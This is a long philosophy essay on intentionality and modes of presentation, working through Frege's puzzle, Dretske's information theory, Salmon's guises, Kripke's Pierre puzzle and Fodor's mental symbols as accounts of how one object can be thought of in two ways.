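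Suppose that a detective who knows all about Ortcutt tells a colleague, "Ortcutt's neighbour Ralph believes him to be a spy." This *de re* report leaves out the hat, but Ralph's state of mind hasn't changed, and he still thinks of Ortcutt as a man in a hat. One belief can therefore have both an opaque and a transparent report. A transparent report leaves out how the believer thinks of the object, but this doesn't show that the believer thinks of it in no particular way, just as "she bought a car" doesn't show that the car has no colour.

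Reports of seeing work the same way. If Hendrix saw Dylan, then he saw Zimmerman. That report is transparent, but Hendrix may still have seen the man in some particular way. Mitchell makes this point about a desk in *Another Look at Mode Intentionalism*. To see a desk is to see it as being some way, for instance as a certain shade of brown.

### Oedipus at the wedding

Since reports can't settle the matter, the main argument that mental states are sensitive to presentation starts from what people do. In Sophocles' play, Oedipus marries Jocasta without knowing that she is his mother, and blinds himself when he finds out. Like Lois, he had made no mistake in logic. Jocasta was his mother all along, so the change that explains his behavior must be in Oedipus.

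Something similar happens with desires. *Intentionality and the Mental*, a handout for a metaphysics course, gives the example of a basketball coach who wants to find the tallest person on campus. That person is also his most severe critic and the greatest serial killer of basketball coaches in history. The coach may well not want to find his most severe critic, and he would presumably avoid this person if he knew who it was.

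But both examples rely on descriptions, "mother" and "critic", so they don't show that anyone thinks of the same person in two ways. Oedipus may think of Jocasta in only one way and not know that she gave birth to him.

Ralph believes of one man both that he is a spy and that he isn't, so Ralph is not just missing a fact about Ortcutt. Suppose he phones the police when the man in the brown hat goes by, and votes for Ortcutt as treasurer of the tennis club. If each belief consisted only of a man and a property, nothing in the two beliefs would explain why the first leads to the phone call and the second to the vote.

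If someone whispers to Ralph that the man in the hat is Ortcutt, he may put down the phone, even though the street looks the same as before. The whisper has changed Ralph by connecting his two ways of thinking of one man. A sceptic might reply that Ralph acts differently because a hat on the street is a different stimulus from a name on a ballot, but that doesn't explain why he would put down the phone while looking at the same scene.

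Searle (1990), in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, says that intentional states have an "aspectual shape", meaning that they represent things under particular aspects, which are essential to the state's identity. Kriegel (2003), in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, gives the example of someone who unconsciously believes that the evening star is beautiful. The belief is about Venus, but as the evening star and not as the morning star. This is consistent with Searle's point about reports, since the belief's truth still depends on Venus even though the aspect determines which belief it is.

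The argument from action supports this for Ralph, but not for every intentional state. Kriegel describes a fish that detects a whale and flees. He suggests there may be no fact about whether the fish's state concerns a whale or, for example, undetached parts of a whale, and that the state could still explain why the fish fled. If the fish never treats the two differently, its behaviour gives us no reason to credit it with one aspect rather than the other.

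### Is the difference in what Ralph believes?

Even if there is a difference in Ralph, it may not be a difference in content. Nathan Salmon thinks that substitution in belief reports only seems to fail. On his view, what Lois believes is just that a certain man has a certain property, and she believes it under one "guise" but not under another. "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" is therefore true, but it sounds wrong because it suggests that she would accept the sentence "Clark Kent is strong". Salmon explains our reaction to the report using pragmatics, the study of what speakers convey beyond what their sentences mean. Pragmatics alone would not explain why Lois acts as she does, so he uses guises to explain her behaviour.

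Attitudes are normally types of state such as judging, hoping and wondering, and Mitchell warns against confusing these types with modes of presentation. Lois's two states are both beliefs, so if guises belong to the attitude, the difference between her states must be in *how* she believes something.

Inference gives a reason to put presentation into content after all. Lois believes that Superman can fly and that Clark Kent is a reporter. If the contents of these beliefs involve only the man and his properties, they jointly guarantee that some reporter can fly. But Lois would be reckless to draw that conclusion. If contents include presentations, we can say that the conclusion doesn't follow from what she believes without the further premise that Superman is Clark Kent.

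Agreement gives a reason to leave presentation out of content. Clark's adoptive mother thinks of him as the boy she raised. If she and Lois both say that he is brave, they surely agree about something, although they think of him differently. A theorist who puts presentation into content has to explain what they agree about, perhaps by saying that their different contents are about the same man. If a theorist leaves presentation out, guises are needed to explain which inferences are reasonable. Both theories can explain the agreement and the inferences, so Ralph's phone call doesn't decide between them, but it does count against the view that the difference lies only in our reports.

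### Relations that ignore descriptions

Most relations hold between things however we describe them. If Jacques Chirac kicked Lionel Jospin, and Jospin was the French prime minister in 2001, then Chirac kicked the man who was prime minister in 2001. The same is true of touching, referring and causing. If "Clark Kent" refers to a man, and that man is Superman, then "Clark Kent" refers to Superman. If a spark caused a fire, and the fire was the event that upset the landlord, then the spark caused the event that upset the landlord.

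The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem for theories on which a concept refers to whatever caused it. An ancient Greek had one concept from seeing Venus in the evening and another from seeing it in the morning. The same planet caused both concepts, so a theory that appeals only to the planet can't distinguish them.

Bourget and Mendelovici, in *Is Intentionality a Relation?*, develop the worry in a dialogue. One character, Concretus, holds that to think about the singer Justin Bieber is to stand in a relation to Bieber himself. Bourget and Mendelovici note that this view struggles with thoughts that represent one person in two ways, because both thoughts would be related to the same person. The other character, Abstractus, adds that what we represent affects what we go on to think and do, whereas being taller than something, or within two metres of it, has no such effect.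 He says the same of causation. Concretus replies that aboutness may be a basic relation unlike all the others, which Abstractus finds ad hoc.

Abstractus would relate the thinker to abstract contents instead of everyday objects. This provides enough contents, since there can be a separate one for Bieber under each set of features. But we would still need to explain how a brain comes to be related to one abstract content rather than another.

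Searle thinks no description of neurons could do this. As Kriegel reconstructs his argument, there is no aspectual shape at the level of neurons, so an unconscious belief can be about Venus *as the evening star* only because it would present Venus that way if it were conscious. Searle concludes that every intentional state must be at least potentially conscious.

Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, object that Searle never explains what consciousness contributes. They say he argues only that he can't think of anything else that could make the same contribution. They also doubt that every unconscious state could have been conscious. When a word is on the tip of your tongue, you can often guess its first letter and how many syllables it has. Recalling the word has very different effects, so it may be a different mental event rather than the same one made conscious. They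 admit that this objection is technical.

Kriegel himself argues that a conscious thought gets its aspect either from some subtle natural relation between the brain and the world or from something outside nature. If the relation is natural, Searle has given no reason why unconscious states couldn't have it too. So anyone who thinks the mind is part of the natural world should look for the relation before deciding that neurons can't have it.

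### Dretske's gauge

The philosopher Fred Dretske looked for this sensitivity to description in laws of nature. A report of a kick stays true however we describe the thing kicked, but a statement of a law can stop being a law when we describe the same things differently. For example, it is a law that copper conducts electricity. Even if a museum's catalogue listed all copper things and nothing else, it would not be a law that things in the catalogue conduct electricity. A law connects properties, and two properties can belong to exactly the same things without appearing in the same laws.

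Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, uses this to define what information a signal carries. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is F if and only if

- P(*s* is F | *r*, *k*) = 1, and
- P(*s* is F | *k*) < 1,

where *k* is what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given the reading, there is certain to be some, although this was not certain beforehand.

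The probabilities must reflect laws rather than mere frequencies. Suppose that every sphere in a nursery happens to be plastic, and that some state in a child's brain occurs only when she sees a sphere. Every time it occurs, she is looking at something plastic, so counting cases would give a probability of 1 that the object is plastic. But the state would still occur if someone brought in a wooden ball, because it depends on the object's shape and not its material. Dretske concludes that the state can carry the information that the object is spherical without carrying the information that it is plastic.

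We therefore can't freely swap terms that apply to the same things when we describe what information a signal carries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a compass, which carries information about where the North Pole is but not about where polar bears live, even if they all live at the Pole. Nobody thinks a compass has a mind, but reports of what it indicates fail a version of the substitution test. Dretske claims only that his account gives signals "a degree of intentionality".

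How large a degree depends on what ties two properties together:

| A fact, and another that accompanies it | What ties them together | Can a signal carry the first without the second? | Can a person believe the first without the second? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is spherical; it is plastic | Accident | Yes | Yes |
| Current is flowing; there is a voltage difference | Law of nature | No | Yes |
| It is a square; it is a rectangle | Geometry | No | Yes |
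| Superman is here; Clark Kent is here | Identity | No | Yes |

Dretske accepts the result for squares. He says that one piece of information is nested in another, and he wants this because information could not otherwise pass along a chain. If a sound carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then the sound carries that information too. Taking only the most specific nested item as what a thought is about would keep a thought about squares from also being a thought about rectangles, but it would not separate "Superman is here" from "Clark Kent is here", because neither is more specific than the other.

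The *k* in the definition stands for what the receiver already knows, and it lets one signal inform two people differently. If you learn that your opponent's knight is not on a certain square, you can tell where it is only if you already know that the other squares it could have reached are occupied. Your prior knowledge helps by ruling out possibilities. But *k* can't separate the information that Superman is in the room from the information that Clark Kent is, because there is no possible situation in which one is there and the other isn't. Lois's not knowing that they are the same person doesn't make such a situation possible. Kriegel raises the same kind of difficulty with rabbits and undetached rabbit parts, which no causal or informational relation seems to distinguish.

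So lawful dependence can make a physical state sensitive to one property of an object and not to another that accompanies it. But it can't distinguish Lois's two beliefs by the facts they depend on, since whatever depends on Superman depends on Clark Kent. Two states built from such relations can still differ in other ways. One state in Lois might respond to a cape overhead and send her running to the window, while another might respond to a pair of glasses across the office and send her back to her typing. Both would be related to the same man, and nothing in this example requires them to differ in vehicle format.

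## What makes two ways of presenting an object different?

Frege found a problem like Lois's in two names for the planet Venus. The ancient Greeks used "Hesperus" for a bright body they saw in the evening and "Phosphorus" for one they saw before dawn, and it took observation to establish that these were one planet. Compare two sentences:

- Hesperus is Hesperus.
- Hesperus is Phosphorus.

Anyone who knows the name "Hesperus" can tell that Hesperus is Hesperus without looking at the sky, but people had to discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus. If a name contributes only the object it stands for to the meaning of a sentence, both statements mean that Venus is Venus, and it is hard to see how either could inform anyone.

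By 1892 Frege had given up his earlier view that identity sentences are about names. On that view, "Hesperus is Phosphorus" means that the two names stand for the same thing. But people can use any name for any object, so the sentence would express only a fact about how the Greeks used words, rather than a fact about astronomy.

Frege's new answer was that a name has a sense as well as a reference. The reference is the object, and the sense contains the way in which the object is given. He illustrated this with three lines, a, b and c, each joining a corner of a triangle to the midpoint of the opposite side. All three cross at one point, so "the point where a meets b" and "the point where b meets c" have the same reference. But they present that point in different ways, and it takes some geometry to find out that it is the same point. Many senses can share a reference, though each sense determines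 at most one. Frege called the sense of a whole sentence a thought.

Frege also held that a name changes its reference inside a belief report. "Hesperus" refers to the planet Venus in "Hesperus is shining", but to its usual sense in "Ava believes that Hesperus is shining". Because "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" have different senses, they don't co-refer inside the report. So on Frege's view, substitution of co-referring terms never fails, and it only seems to fail here if we assume that the names still refer to Venus.

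The rule makes some pronouns hard to explain. Someone can say, "Ava believes that Hesperus is shining, and it is." The word "it" clearly refers to a planet and seems to take its reference from "Hesperus". If "Hesperus" refers to a sense here, Frege's followers must also explain how "it" can refer to the planet.

### When are there two senses?

Frege's test for a difference in sense is whether a rational person could accept one thought and doubt the other at the same time. In the version for sentences in the lecture notes *Frege's theory of sense*, two sentences differ in cognitive significance if and only if a rational agent who understands both could take some attitude to one without taking it to the other. The test also applies to sentences that aren't identity statements. For example, you could accept "Yesterday morning I was looking at the morning star" and reject the same sentence with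 "evening star" in place of "morning star".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rational person, Ava, who sees Hesperus shining and believes that it is shining. She thinks "Phosphorus" names some other planet, which she isn't looking at, so she does not accept that Phosphorus is shining. She understands both names well enough to use them and has made no logical error, so by Frege's test the two thoughts are different.

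The test shows that there are two senses, but not what either one is. A common answer is that the sense of a name is a description the speaker would give if asked who or what the name stands for. One person might identify Aristotle as the philosopher who taught Alexander the Great, and another as the philosopher from Stagira who studied with Plato. Bertrand Russell also gave this answer for ordinary names. Most philosophers have taken it to be Frege's view, though the British philosopher Michael Dummett denied that it was.

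Kripke (1979) argues in *A Puzzle about Belief* that the descriptions people associate with names can't explain what makes two ways of presenting an object different. Many people would describe Richard Feynman and Murray Gell-Mann each as a leading theoretical physicist, yet can still ask whether they are one physicist or two. Similarly, someone who knows only that "Cicero" and "Tully" each name a famous Roman orator might accept "Cicero was bald" and reject "Tully was bald". The two names then have different senses by Frege's test, but the description theory gives them the same sense.

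The theory also implies that people who associate different descriptions with a name are, strictly speaking, using different languages. We ordinarily say that some people don't know that Cicero is Tully, but Kripke points out that if everyone attaches their own sense to each name, there is no single fact that these people don't know.

Frege's test is hard to apply because it is unclear how much a person has to know to understand a word. "Furze" and "gorse" are two names for the same shrub, and most people count them as synonyms. But someone could learn each from a different neighbour, use both normally, and still wonder whether they were the same plant. If he understands both words, the test implies that they differ in sense and so aren't synonyms, but if he doesn't, it is hard to say what he has failed to learn.

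### Functions from possible worlds

Sense is hard to define precisely, so many logicians have worked with intension, a more tractable technical notion. Like predicates, names and sentences have extensions. A name's extension is the object it refers to, and a sentence's extension is its truth value. An expression's intension is a function from each possible world to the expression's extension in that world. A sentence's intension is therefore a function from possible worlds to truth values, which amounts to the set of worlds where the sentence is true.

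Intensions separate a name from a description that happens to fit the same object. Imagine a world in which Venus is too dim to see and Jupiter is the brightest planet in the evening:

| Expression | Extension in the actual world | Extension in the imagined world |
|---|---|---|
| Hesperus | Venus | Venus |
| Phosphorus | Venus | Venus |
| The brightest planet in the evening sky | Venus | Jupiter |

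The description has a different function from the names. This explains why "Hesperus might not have been the brightest planet in the evening sky" is true, although Hesperus is in fact the brightest planet there. Similarly, Kripke notes that the smallest prime is necessarily even, but that if Jones's favourite number is the smallest prime, it still isn't necessary that Jones's favourite number is even.

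But the rows for "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are identical, and adding more worlds would not make them differ. Both names are rigid, meaning each refers to the same object in every world where it refers to anything. "Hesperus is Phosphorus" therefore has the same intension as "Hesperus is Hesperus".

"Hesperus is Hesperus" has the same intension as "There is no largest prime number", since both are true in every possible world. If believing something were just a relation to a set of worlds, anyone who believed that Hesperus is Hesperus would believe every theorem of mathematics. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience. It arises because sets with the same members are the same set, and it remains whichever possible worlds we include.

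A context is hyperintensional if swapping expressions that have the same intension can change the truth of the whole sentence. "Ava believes that ..." appears to be hyperintensional, but "Necessarily ..." is not, which is why possible worlds work so well for analyzing necessity.

### Finer tools

One repair is to add structure to meanings, an approach that Muskens traces from Carnap to David Lewis and Max Cresswell in *Intensional Models for the Theory of Types*. In Lewis's version, the meaning of a sentence is a tree that follows its grammar, with a grammatical category and an intension at each node. "2 + 2 = 4" and "There is no largest prime number" have the same intension at the top node but different trees, so a person can believe one without believing the other.

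A related approach treats meanings as procedures. Raclavský (2025), in *Two Cases of Deduction with Non-referring Descriptions*, gives the example of "3 × 1" and "5 − 2", which express two different computations of the number three. Someone who has done only the multiplication does not yet know that the subtraction gives the same result.

Structure helps with the arithmetic case but not yet with Ava's. "Hesperus is shining" and "Phosphorus is shining" have the same grammar, and their corresponding words have the same intension, so the sentences have the same tree. If each name's procedure is just to deliver Venus, the procedures match too. A structured theory can distinguish the two sentences only if it puts something finer than an ordinary intension at the name's node.

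Muskens takes a more general route. His models use two functions. A function I takes each expression to its intension, which can be almost any abstract object, and a function E takes the intensions of predicates, relations and sentences to their extensions. Two intensions can have the same extension. For the shrub, this gives

- I("furze") ≠ I("gorse"), but
- E(I("furze")) = E(I("gorse")).

Classical type theory, in its usual models, rules this out with an axiom of extensionality, which implies that predicates true of exactly the same things share all their properties. If Ann believed that furze was growing on the hill, she would have to believe that gorse was growing there too. Muskens gives up the axiom but leaves "and", "not", "every" and the other logical words unchanged. His models can contain two or more propositions, each either true or false. E gives no extensions to names of plain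 individuals, so to apply this to Venus we can treat "is Hesperus" and "is Phosphorus" as two predicates that are true only of Venus.

Muskens deliberately leaves open what intensions are, and wants a logic that all sides can share. The models allow Ava's beliefs to have different contents, but they don't explain why the contents differ. The logic would let a logician treat "Hesperus" in roman type and "Hesperus" in italics as two predicates with two intensions. She would need something like Frege's test to decide which distinctions to draw.

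### Inside the content or outside it

Frege places the difference between Ava's two thoughts inside their content, while Nathan Salmon places it outside. Salmon defends Millianism, named after John Stuart Mill. In *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, he defines it as the doctrine that the semantic content of a name is just the thing it designates. Foster, in *A Puzzle about Kripke's Puzzle*, quotes an earlier paper in which Salmon makes the same claim about "he" and other simple terms. On this view, the content of "Hesperus is shining" is made up of Venus and the property of shining. Philosophers also call the view Russellian, because Russell thought much the same about sentences containing what he called genuine names.

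Salmon analyses belief with a three-place relation, which we can write as BEL. It holds between a person, a proposition and a guise under which the person takes the proposition. Let p be the proposition that Venus is shining:

- BEL(Ava, p, evening guise) is true.
- BEL(Ava, p, morning guise) is false.
- Ava believes p if and only if there is *some* guise g such that BEL(Ava, p, g).

It follows that Ava believes that Phosphorus is shining, whatever she says about it. If she insists that Phosphorus is not shining, she also believes the negation of p. In *Illogical Belief* (1989), Salmon replies to objections from Kripke and Stephen Schiffer, which he thinks depend on principles about belief and deductive reasoning. On a theory with guises, for instance, it isn't obvious that a rational person who believes something is entitled to draw its trivial consequences, because she may take the premise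 and the conclusion under guises that hide the connection between them.

Mark Crimmins and John Perry proposed in 1989 that belief reports are partly about the believer's notions. A notion is an item in one person's mind, something like a file on an object, and Ava has two for Venus. (Whether notions could be symbols in the head is a further question.) On their account, Ava still believes the Russellian proposition about the planet, but a speaker who says "Ava believes that Phosphorus is shining" also claims that she believes it through her morning notion. No word in the sentence stands for that notion. The context supplies it, just as it supplies a place when someone looks out of the window and says "It's raining".

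This lets Crimmins and Perry agree with most people that the report about Phosphorus is false, while keeping presentation out of the content. But a speaker would have to refer to a particular notion in someone else's mind. People often report the beliefs of strangers, and many would be surprised to hear that they were talking about notions.

David Chalmers's two-dimensional theory gives each expression two intensions. A name's secondary intension is what it picks out in worlds that might have been, given what it actually refers to. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both pick out Venus in all of these worlds, so they have the same secondary intension. A name's primary intension is what it refers to in a world if that world turns out to be the one we live in. If Mars turned out to be the bright body in the evening sky and Venus the one in the morning sky, "Hesperus" would refer to Mars and "Phosphorus"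 to Venus, so their primary intensions differ. Chalmers marks a person and a time in each world used for primary intensions, because what counts as "the evening sky" depends on where you are.

Kripke considered an earlier version of this view, on which names are rigid but speakers fix their references in different ways. It would be Millian about necessity and Fregean about belief. He thought it plausible for "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", since speakers conventionally use the first for Venus seen in the evening and the second for Venus seen in the morning. But he asked what conventional difference of this kind there could be between "Cicero" and "Tully", or between "Holland" and "the Netherlands".

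A two-dimensionalist can answer that the difference needn't be conventional. It might vary from speaker to speaker, and for some people it could just be the description "the man my teachers called 'Tully'". That works, but it brings back the worry that others who talk about Cicero don't share a content so tied to one person's schooling. Primary intensions also can't distinguish two truths that we can know by reasoning alone, such as two theorems of arithmetic, so the two-dimensionalist has to add structure as well.

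Here is what each theory does with Ava, on the assumption that she does believe that Hesperus is shining.

| Theory | In the content | Outside the content | Does Ava believe that Phosphorus is shining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frege | A different sense for each name | The planet, which both senses determine | No |
| Possible-world intensions | One function, which returns Venus in every world | Everything about evening and morning | Yes |
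| Structured intensions | The same function, at a node in a tree | Everything about evening and morning | Yes |
| Muskens | Two intensions, if the model assigns two | What the intensions are | No, in a model that says so |
| Salmon | Venus and the property of shining | Guises | Yes |
| Crimmins and Perry | Venus and the property of shining | Ava's notions, though the report is partly about them | No, in most contexts |
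| Chalmers | A shared secondary intension and two primary ones | Whatever in Ava gives her words those intensions | No, in most contexts |

Kripke's puzzle makes it much harder to rely on Ava's own words as evidence for answering "no". That answer seems like common sense because she says herself that Phosphorus isn't shining.

### Pierre

The argument that Lois and Ava do not believe the swapped sentence relies on disquotation, which treats what speakers sincerely say as what they believe. Kripke adds a principle of translation, that the translation of a true sentence into another language is also true. Both principles seem hard to deny, and Kripke then applies them in a story.

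1. Pierre lives in France and speaks only French. He has heard good things about London, and says "Londres est jolie".
2. By disquotation in French, *Pierre croit que Londres est jolie*.
3. By translation, Pierre believes that London is pretty.
4. Pierre moves to an ugly part of London and picks up English from his neighbours, none of whom know French. He learns that the city he lives in is called "London", and does not realise that it is the city he used to call "Londres". He accepts "London is not pretty".
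5. By disquotation in English, Pierre believes that London is not pretty.

Pierre now has contradictory beliefs. Even if he were a leading logician, he couldn't find his mistake by logic alone, because, as Kripke puts it, he "lacks information, not logical acumen."

The problem gets worse with the companion principle, which treats a lack of assent as a lack of belief. Pierre has no tendency to accept "London is pretty", so by this principle he does not believe that London is pretty. This contradicts step 3, and this time the contradiction is in our description of him.

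The obvious solutions to the puzzle all look bad. It is hard to deny that Pierre still believes London is pretty, because he has not changed his mind about anything he said in France. It is also hard to deny that he believes London is not pretty, because he uses English just as his neighbours do. Kripke supports this second point by imagining an electric shock that wipes out Pierre's memories of France and of French. Pierre would then be exactly like his neighbours, and we would surely say he believed that London is not pretty. Losing memories can't have given him a new belief, so he must have had it before the shock.

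It also doesn't help simply to say that Pierre has both beliefs. Suppose that in France he had accepted only that if New York is pretty, London is too. Together with "London is not pretty", this implies that New York is not pretty. Yet Pierre would be reasoning badly if he drew that conclusion.

The story about Pierre never involves swapping one co-referring English name for another. Sider's *Kripke's Puzzle about Belief* sets the argument about Pierre next to the usual argument about Lois, and their opening steps match almost line for line. The argument about Lois then adds Mill's view, derives a contradiction, and concludes that Mill's view is at fault. But the argument about Pierre reaches a contradiction without Mill's view. Kripke compares this to a mathematician who refutes a hypothesis in topology using a principle of set theory that turns out to be inconsistent by itself. The mathematician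 should then stop blaming the hypothesis.

The puzzle also arises without translation. Peter has heard of a pianist named Paderewski and of a Polish prime minister named Paderewski. Because he doubts that politicians have any gift for music, he concludes that they are two men, when they are the same man. He accepts "Paderewski had musical talent" when thinking of the pianist and rejects it when thinking of the prime minister. So blaming the translation of "Londres" as "London" would not resolve every case. It would also mean that we could say in English only that Pierre believes that *Londres* is pretty, and for similar reasons we might have to stop translating *lapin* as "rabbit".

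Peter's case is also a problem for the version of Frege's test that applies to sentences. That test depends on whether a rational person could take different attitudes to two sentences, and Peter has only one sentence. Some philosophers reply that he really has two names that sound alike, just as English speakers have two words "bank". But the only reason to count two names in Peter's case is that he thinks there are two men. So the test has to apply to his thoughts, and we need a way to tell those apart that doesn't rely on the words he uses.

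Appealing to descriptions doesn't solve the problem for Frege either. Pierre might associate both "Londres" and "London" with the same description, "the capital of England and the home of Buckingham Palace". If he learned this once in French and once in English, he could still think that *Angleterre* and England are two countries, each with its own palace.

### What does the puzzle threaten?

If our principles for reporting belief lead to a contradiction even without substitution, the contradictions we get with substitution are not good evidence against substitution. Holton (2005) concludes that such puzzles can't be used by themselves against Mill, at least until we know what generates them. Kripke thinks it would be foolish to draw any conclusion about substitution, including that Mill was right, until someone understands the paradox.

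Salmon thinks Pierre does understand it. Salmon keeps disquotation, which he regards as close to true by definition, but he rejects the companion principle and takes Pierre as a straightforward counterexample to it. On this view, Pierre has contradictory beliefs, and Ava believes that Phosphorus is shining even though she would not say so.

This removes the contradiction from our description of Pierre, but he can still be charged with being unreasonable. We can use guises to answer that charge, because a person who believes p under one guise and not-p under another can't notice the conflict by thinking alone. But then we need to know people's guises, as well as what they believe, to tell whether they are being reasonable.

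Salmon also reads Kripke as favouring the view that it is neither true nor false that Pierre believes London is pretty. This reading goes further than Kripke did in 1979, when he wrote that he had no firm belief about how to solve the puzzle.

Other philosophers deny that a true belief report must give the content of the belief. According to *Lewis on What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, David Lewis argued that both reports about Pierre are true, but that Pierre believes neither the proposition that "London is pretty" expresses nor the one that "London is not pretty" expresses. In *Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription*, Andreas Kemmerling denies that the reports are true, arguing that we have no principled justification for ascribing either belief to Pierre and some reason to think he has neither.

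Crimmins and Perry have an attractive treatment of the case, on which "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is true when the speaker is talking about the notion Pierre formed in France and false when the speaker is talking about the one he formed in England. We can then say both that Pierre believes London is pretty and that he doesn't without contradicting ourselves, just as two people in different places can say on the telephone that it is raining and that it isn't. The treatment also works for Peter, who has two notions associated with one name. But Crimmins and Perry have to accept that disquotation is safe only while the context stays the same.

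The more serious threat is to the idea that "what Pierre believes" names one definite thing, and that any report of it is either right or wrong. The threat extends beyond belief. In *A Puzzle about Desire (and Intention etc.)*, McGinn imagines Pierre reading a French book about London, mostly about Kensington, and an English one, mostly about Hackney. Pierre ends up both wanting to visit London and wanting not to.

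None of this removes the difference in Pierre. Kripke grants that we can describe his situation completely, and without contradiction, by saying which sentences he accepts and how he learned the names. But to do so we have to mention two names for one city or, in Peter's case, where there is only one name, the two occasions on which he learned it. Every account needs something besides the city and the property of being pretty: Frege uses senses, Salmon guises, Crimmins and Perry notions, and Chalmers primary intensions.

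Philosophers still disagree about whether this finer thing belongs to content. Frege and Chalmers count it as part of what Ava believes, while Salmon, Crimmins and Perry count it as part of how she believes it. Her behavior is consistent with both accounts, as Ralph's phone call was.

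## Can a mental symbol itself be the mode of presentation?

Salmon's guises and Crimmins and Perry's notions help explain why Ava and Pierre act as they do, but it is hard to judge either theory without knowing what guises and notions are. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor's candidate was the mental symbol. He held that people think in an inner language, often called Mentalese, whose words are physical symbols in the brain. If he is right, a mode of presentation is a kind of vehicle, and two thoughts about Venus can differ because they contain different symbols for it.

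### Computing on form alone

David Hume explained trains of thought by association, as when thinking of salt leads to thinking of pepper. Association keeps to a topic, but it doesn't preserve truth, since nothing that is salt is also pepper. Fodor (1998), in *Concepts*, credits the mathematician Alan Turing with the idea that a machine can preserve truth by following rules that depend only on the shapes of symbols. For example, a rule that turns X IS A BROWN COW into X IS BROWN (Fodor writes mental symbols in capitals) works without any information about cows.

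In *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980, reprinted in Haugeland's *Mind Design*), Fodor called this restriction the formality condition. Mental processes respond to the form of mental symbols and have no access to what the symbols refer to, or to whether the thoughts they make up are true. His example is a program by Terry Winograd that seemed to stack blocks, report where they were and discuss its plans in something close to English. No blocks existed, but Winograd had set up the machine's memory as it would have been if they had, so their absence made no difference to the computation.

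Fodor also sketches an argument that the mind could hardly work in any other way. The instructions "If it is raining, take an umbrella" and "If you believe it is raining, take an umbrella" call for different actions whenever the belief is false. But a person trying to follow the first instruction can only find out as best she can whether it is raining and then act on what she believes. Her belief can cause her to take an umbrella, but its being true has no further effect on what she does.

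This suits the kind of explanation psychologists want. Suppose John wants to meet a girl who lives next door. If he thinks of her as the girl next door, we can predict that he will call on his neighbours. But if he thinks she lives in Latvia, we can predict very little from the fact that she lives next door. To explain what John does, we have to classify his desire by how he represents her. The formality condition permits only this kind of classification, because no mechanism can detect from the form of two symbols that they refer to the same person.

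In 1980 Fodor still described thoughts about the Morning Star and the Evening Star as differing in content. By 1998 he held that what reliably causes a symbol fixes its content. If it is a law that water causes occurrences of the symbol WATER, and being water is the same property as being H₂O, then it is also a law that H₂O causes occurrences of WATER. The same reasoning applies to the symbol H2O, so the two symbols have the same content. Fodor still counted them as two concepts, because he took a concept to be a content together with a mode of presentation, and the mode of presentation to be the mental symbol itself.

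### One man, two symbols

Here is how the proposal works for Lois.

1. Her head contains two symbols, SUPERMAN and CLARK. The same man causes tokens of both, so both refer to him.
2. She has stored I LOVE SUPERMAN. She also follows a rule: if I LOVE *x* and *x* IS IN TROUBLE are both in store, with the same symbol in place of *x*, go and help.
3. A colleague says that Clark Kent is in trouble, and Lois stores CLARK IS IN TROUBLE. The symbols don't match, so the rule doesn't apply and she goes on typing.
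4. If the colleague had said "Superman", the symbols would have matched, and Lois would have run to the window.
5. If she later stores SUPERMAN = CLARK, another rule lets her swap one symbol for the other, and news about Clark will also send her running.

The labels are only for the reader's convenience. X17 and X42 would work just as well, as long as the processes in Lois's head can distinguish them.

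Fodor can thus explain presentation-sensitivity causally while holding that the content of each symbol is just the man. Lois can agree with Clark's adoptive mother that he is brave because their beliefs have the same content. Nor is Lois unreasonable if she fails to conclude that some reporter can fly, because no rule that operates on the form of symbols would take her from SUPERMAN CAN FLY and CLARK IS A REPORTER to that conclusion.

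The same explanation applies to words other than names. *Lessons in Mentalese* (Times Higher Education, 1998), a review of *Concepts*, describes a Lois who believes that Superman adores groundhogs and that Clark Kent loathes woodchucks, although groundhogs are woodchucks. She needs two symbols for the man and two for the animal.

Fodor argues that mental symbols serve as modes of presentation better than Frege's senses do. The synonyms "bachelor" and "unmarried man" share a sense, but Fred can wonder whether John understands that bachelors are unmarried men without wondering whether John understands that unmarried men are unmarried men. Senses therefore cannot distinguish Fred's two thoughts.

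Fodor also asks why there should be only one way to grasp a sense. The same diagram can present triangles, equilateral triangles or closed figures in general, depending on how a student uses it. If people could likewise grasp one sense in several ways, it would give them several ways of thinking of its object, and senses couldn't do what Frege introduced them to do. Fodor thinks Frege merely stipulates that this can't happen. If a mode of presentation is something in the head, and its role there determines which one it is, then using it differently means using a different mode of presentation.

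This complaint is fair, but a Fregean could accept most of it and say that the brain uses symbols to keep track of senses. Fodor's argument shows that a theory of senses also needs some mental item to explain action, so it is reasonable to ask what the sense adds.

Fodor faces a harder problem with psychological laws, which he thinks are about content. One such law is, roughly, that people who believe someone they love is in trouble try to help. On his theory of content, Lois believes of the man she loves that he is in trouble, yet she stays at her desk. In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), he treats such cases as exceptions that a law can tolerate, because people who regularly missed identities of this kind would seldom get what they wanted. He compares psychological laws to the rule, implemented by genes, that tall parents have tall children. Rupert (2008), in *Frege's puzzle and Frege cases*,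 defends a related solution that he calls quasi-syntactic, in which the referent alone determines content and the vehicle helps to explain behaviour.

Treating such cases as rare accidents is plausible for Oedipus but less so for Clark Kent, who wears glasses so that people won't recognise him. Aliases and disguises work on nearly everyone, and a psychologist would want a generalisation about them. That generalisation would have to mention how people think of the man in the disguise, which for Fodor means mentioning their mental symbols.

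### When are two tokens the same symbol?

Lois's rule applies only when the *same* symbol occurs twice. A symbol can have many tokens, just as the word "man" can occur several times on a page, so Fodor needs to say when two tokens belong to the same type. To generalise about everyone in Lois's office, he also needs to say when a token in her head and one in her editor's head belong to the same type.

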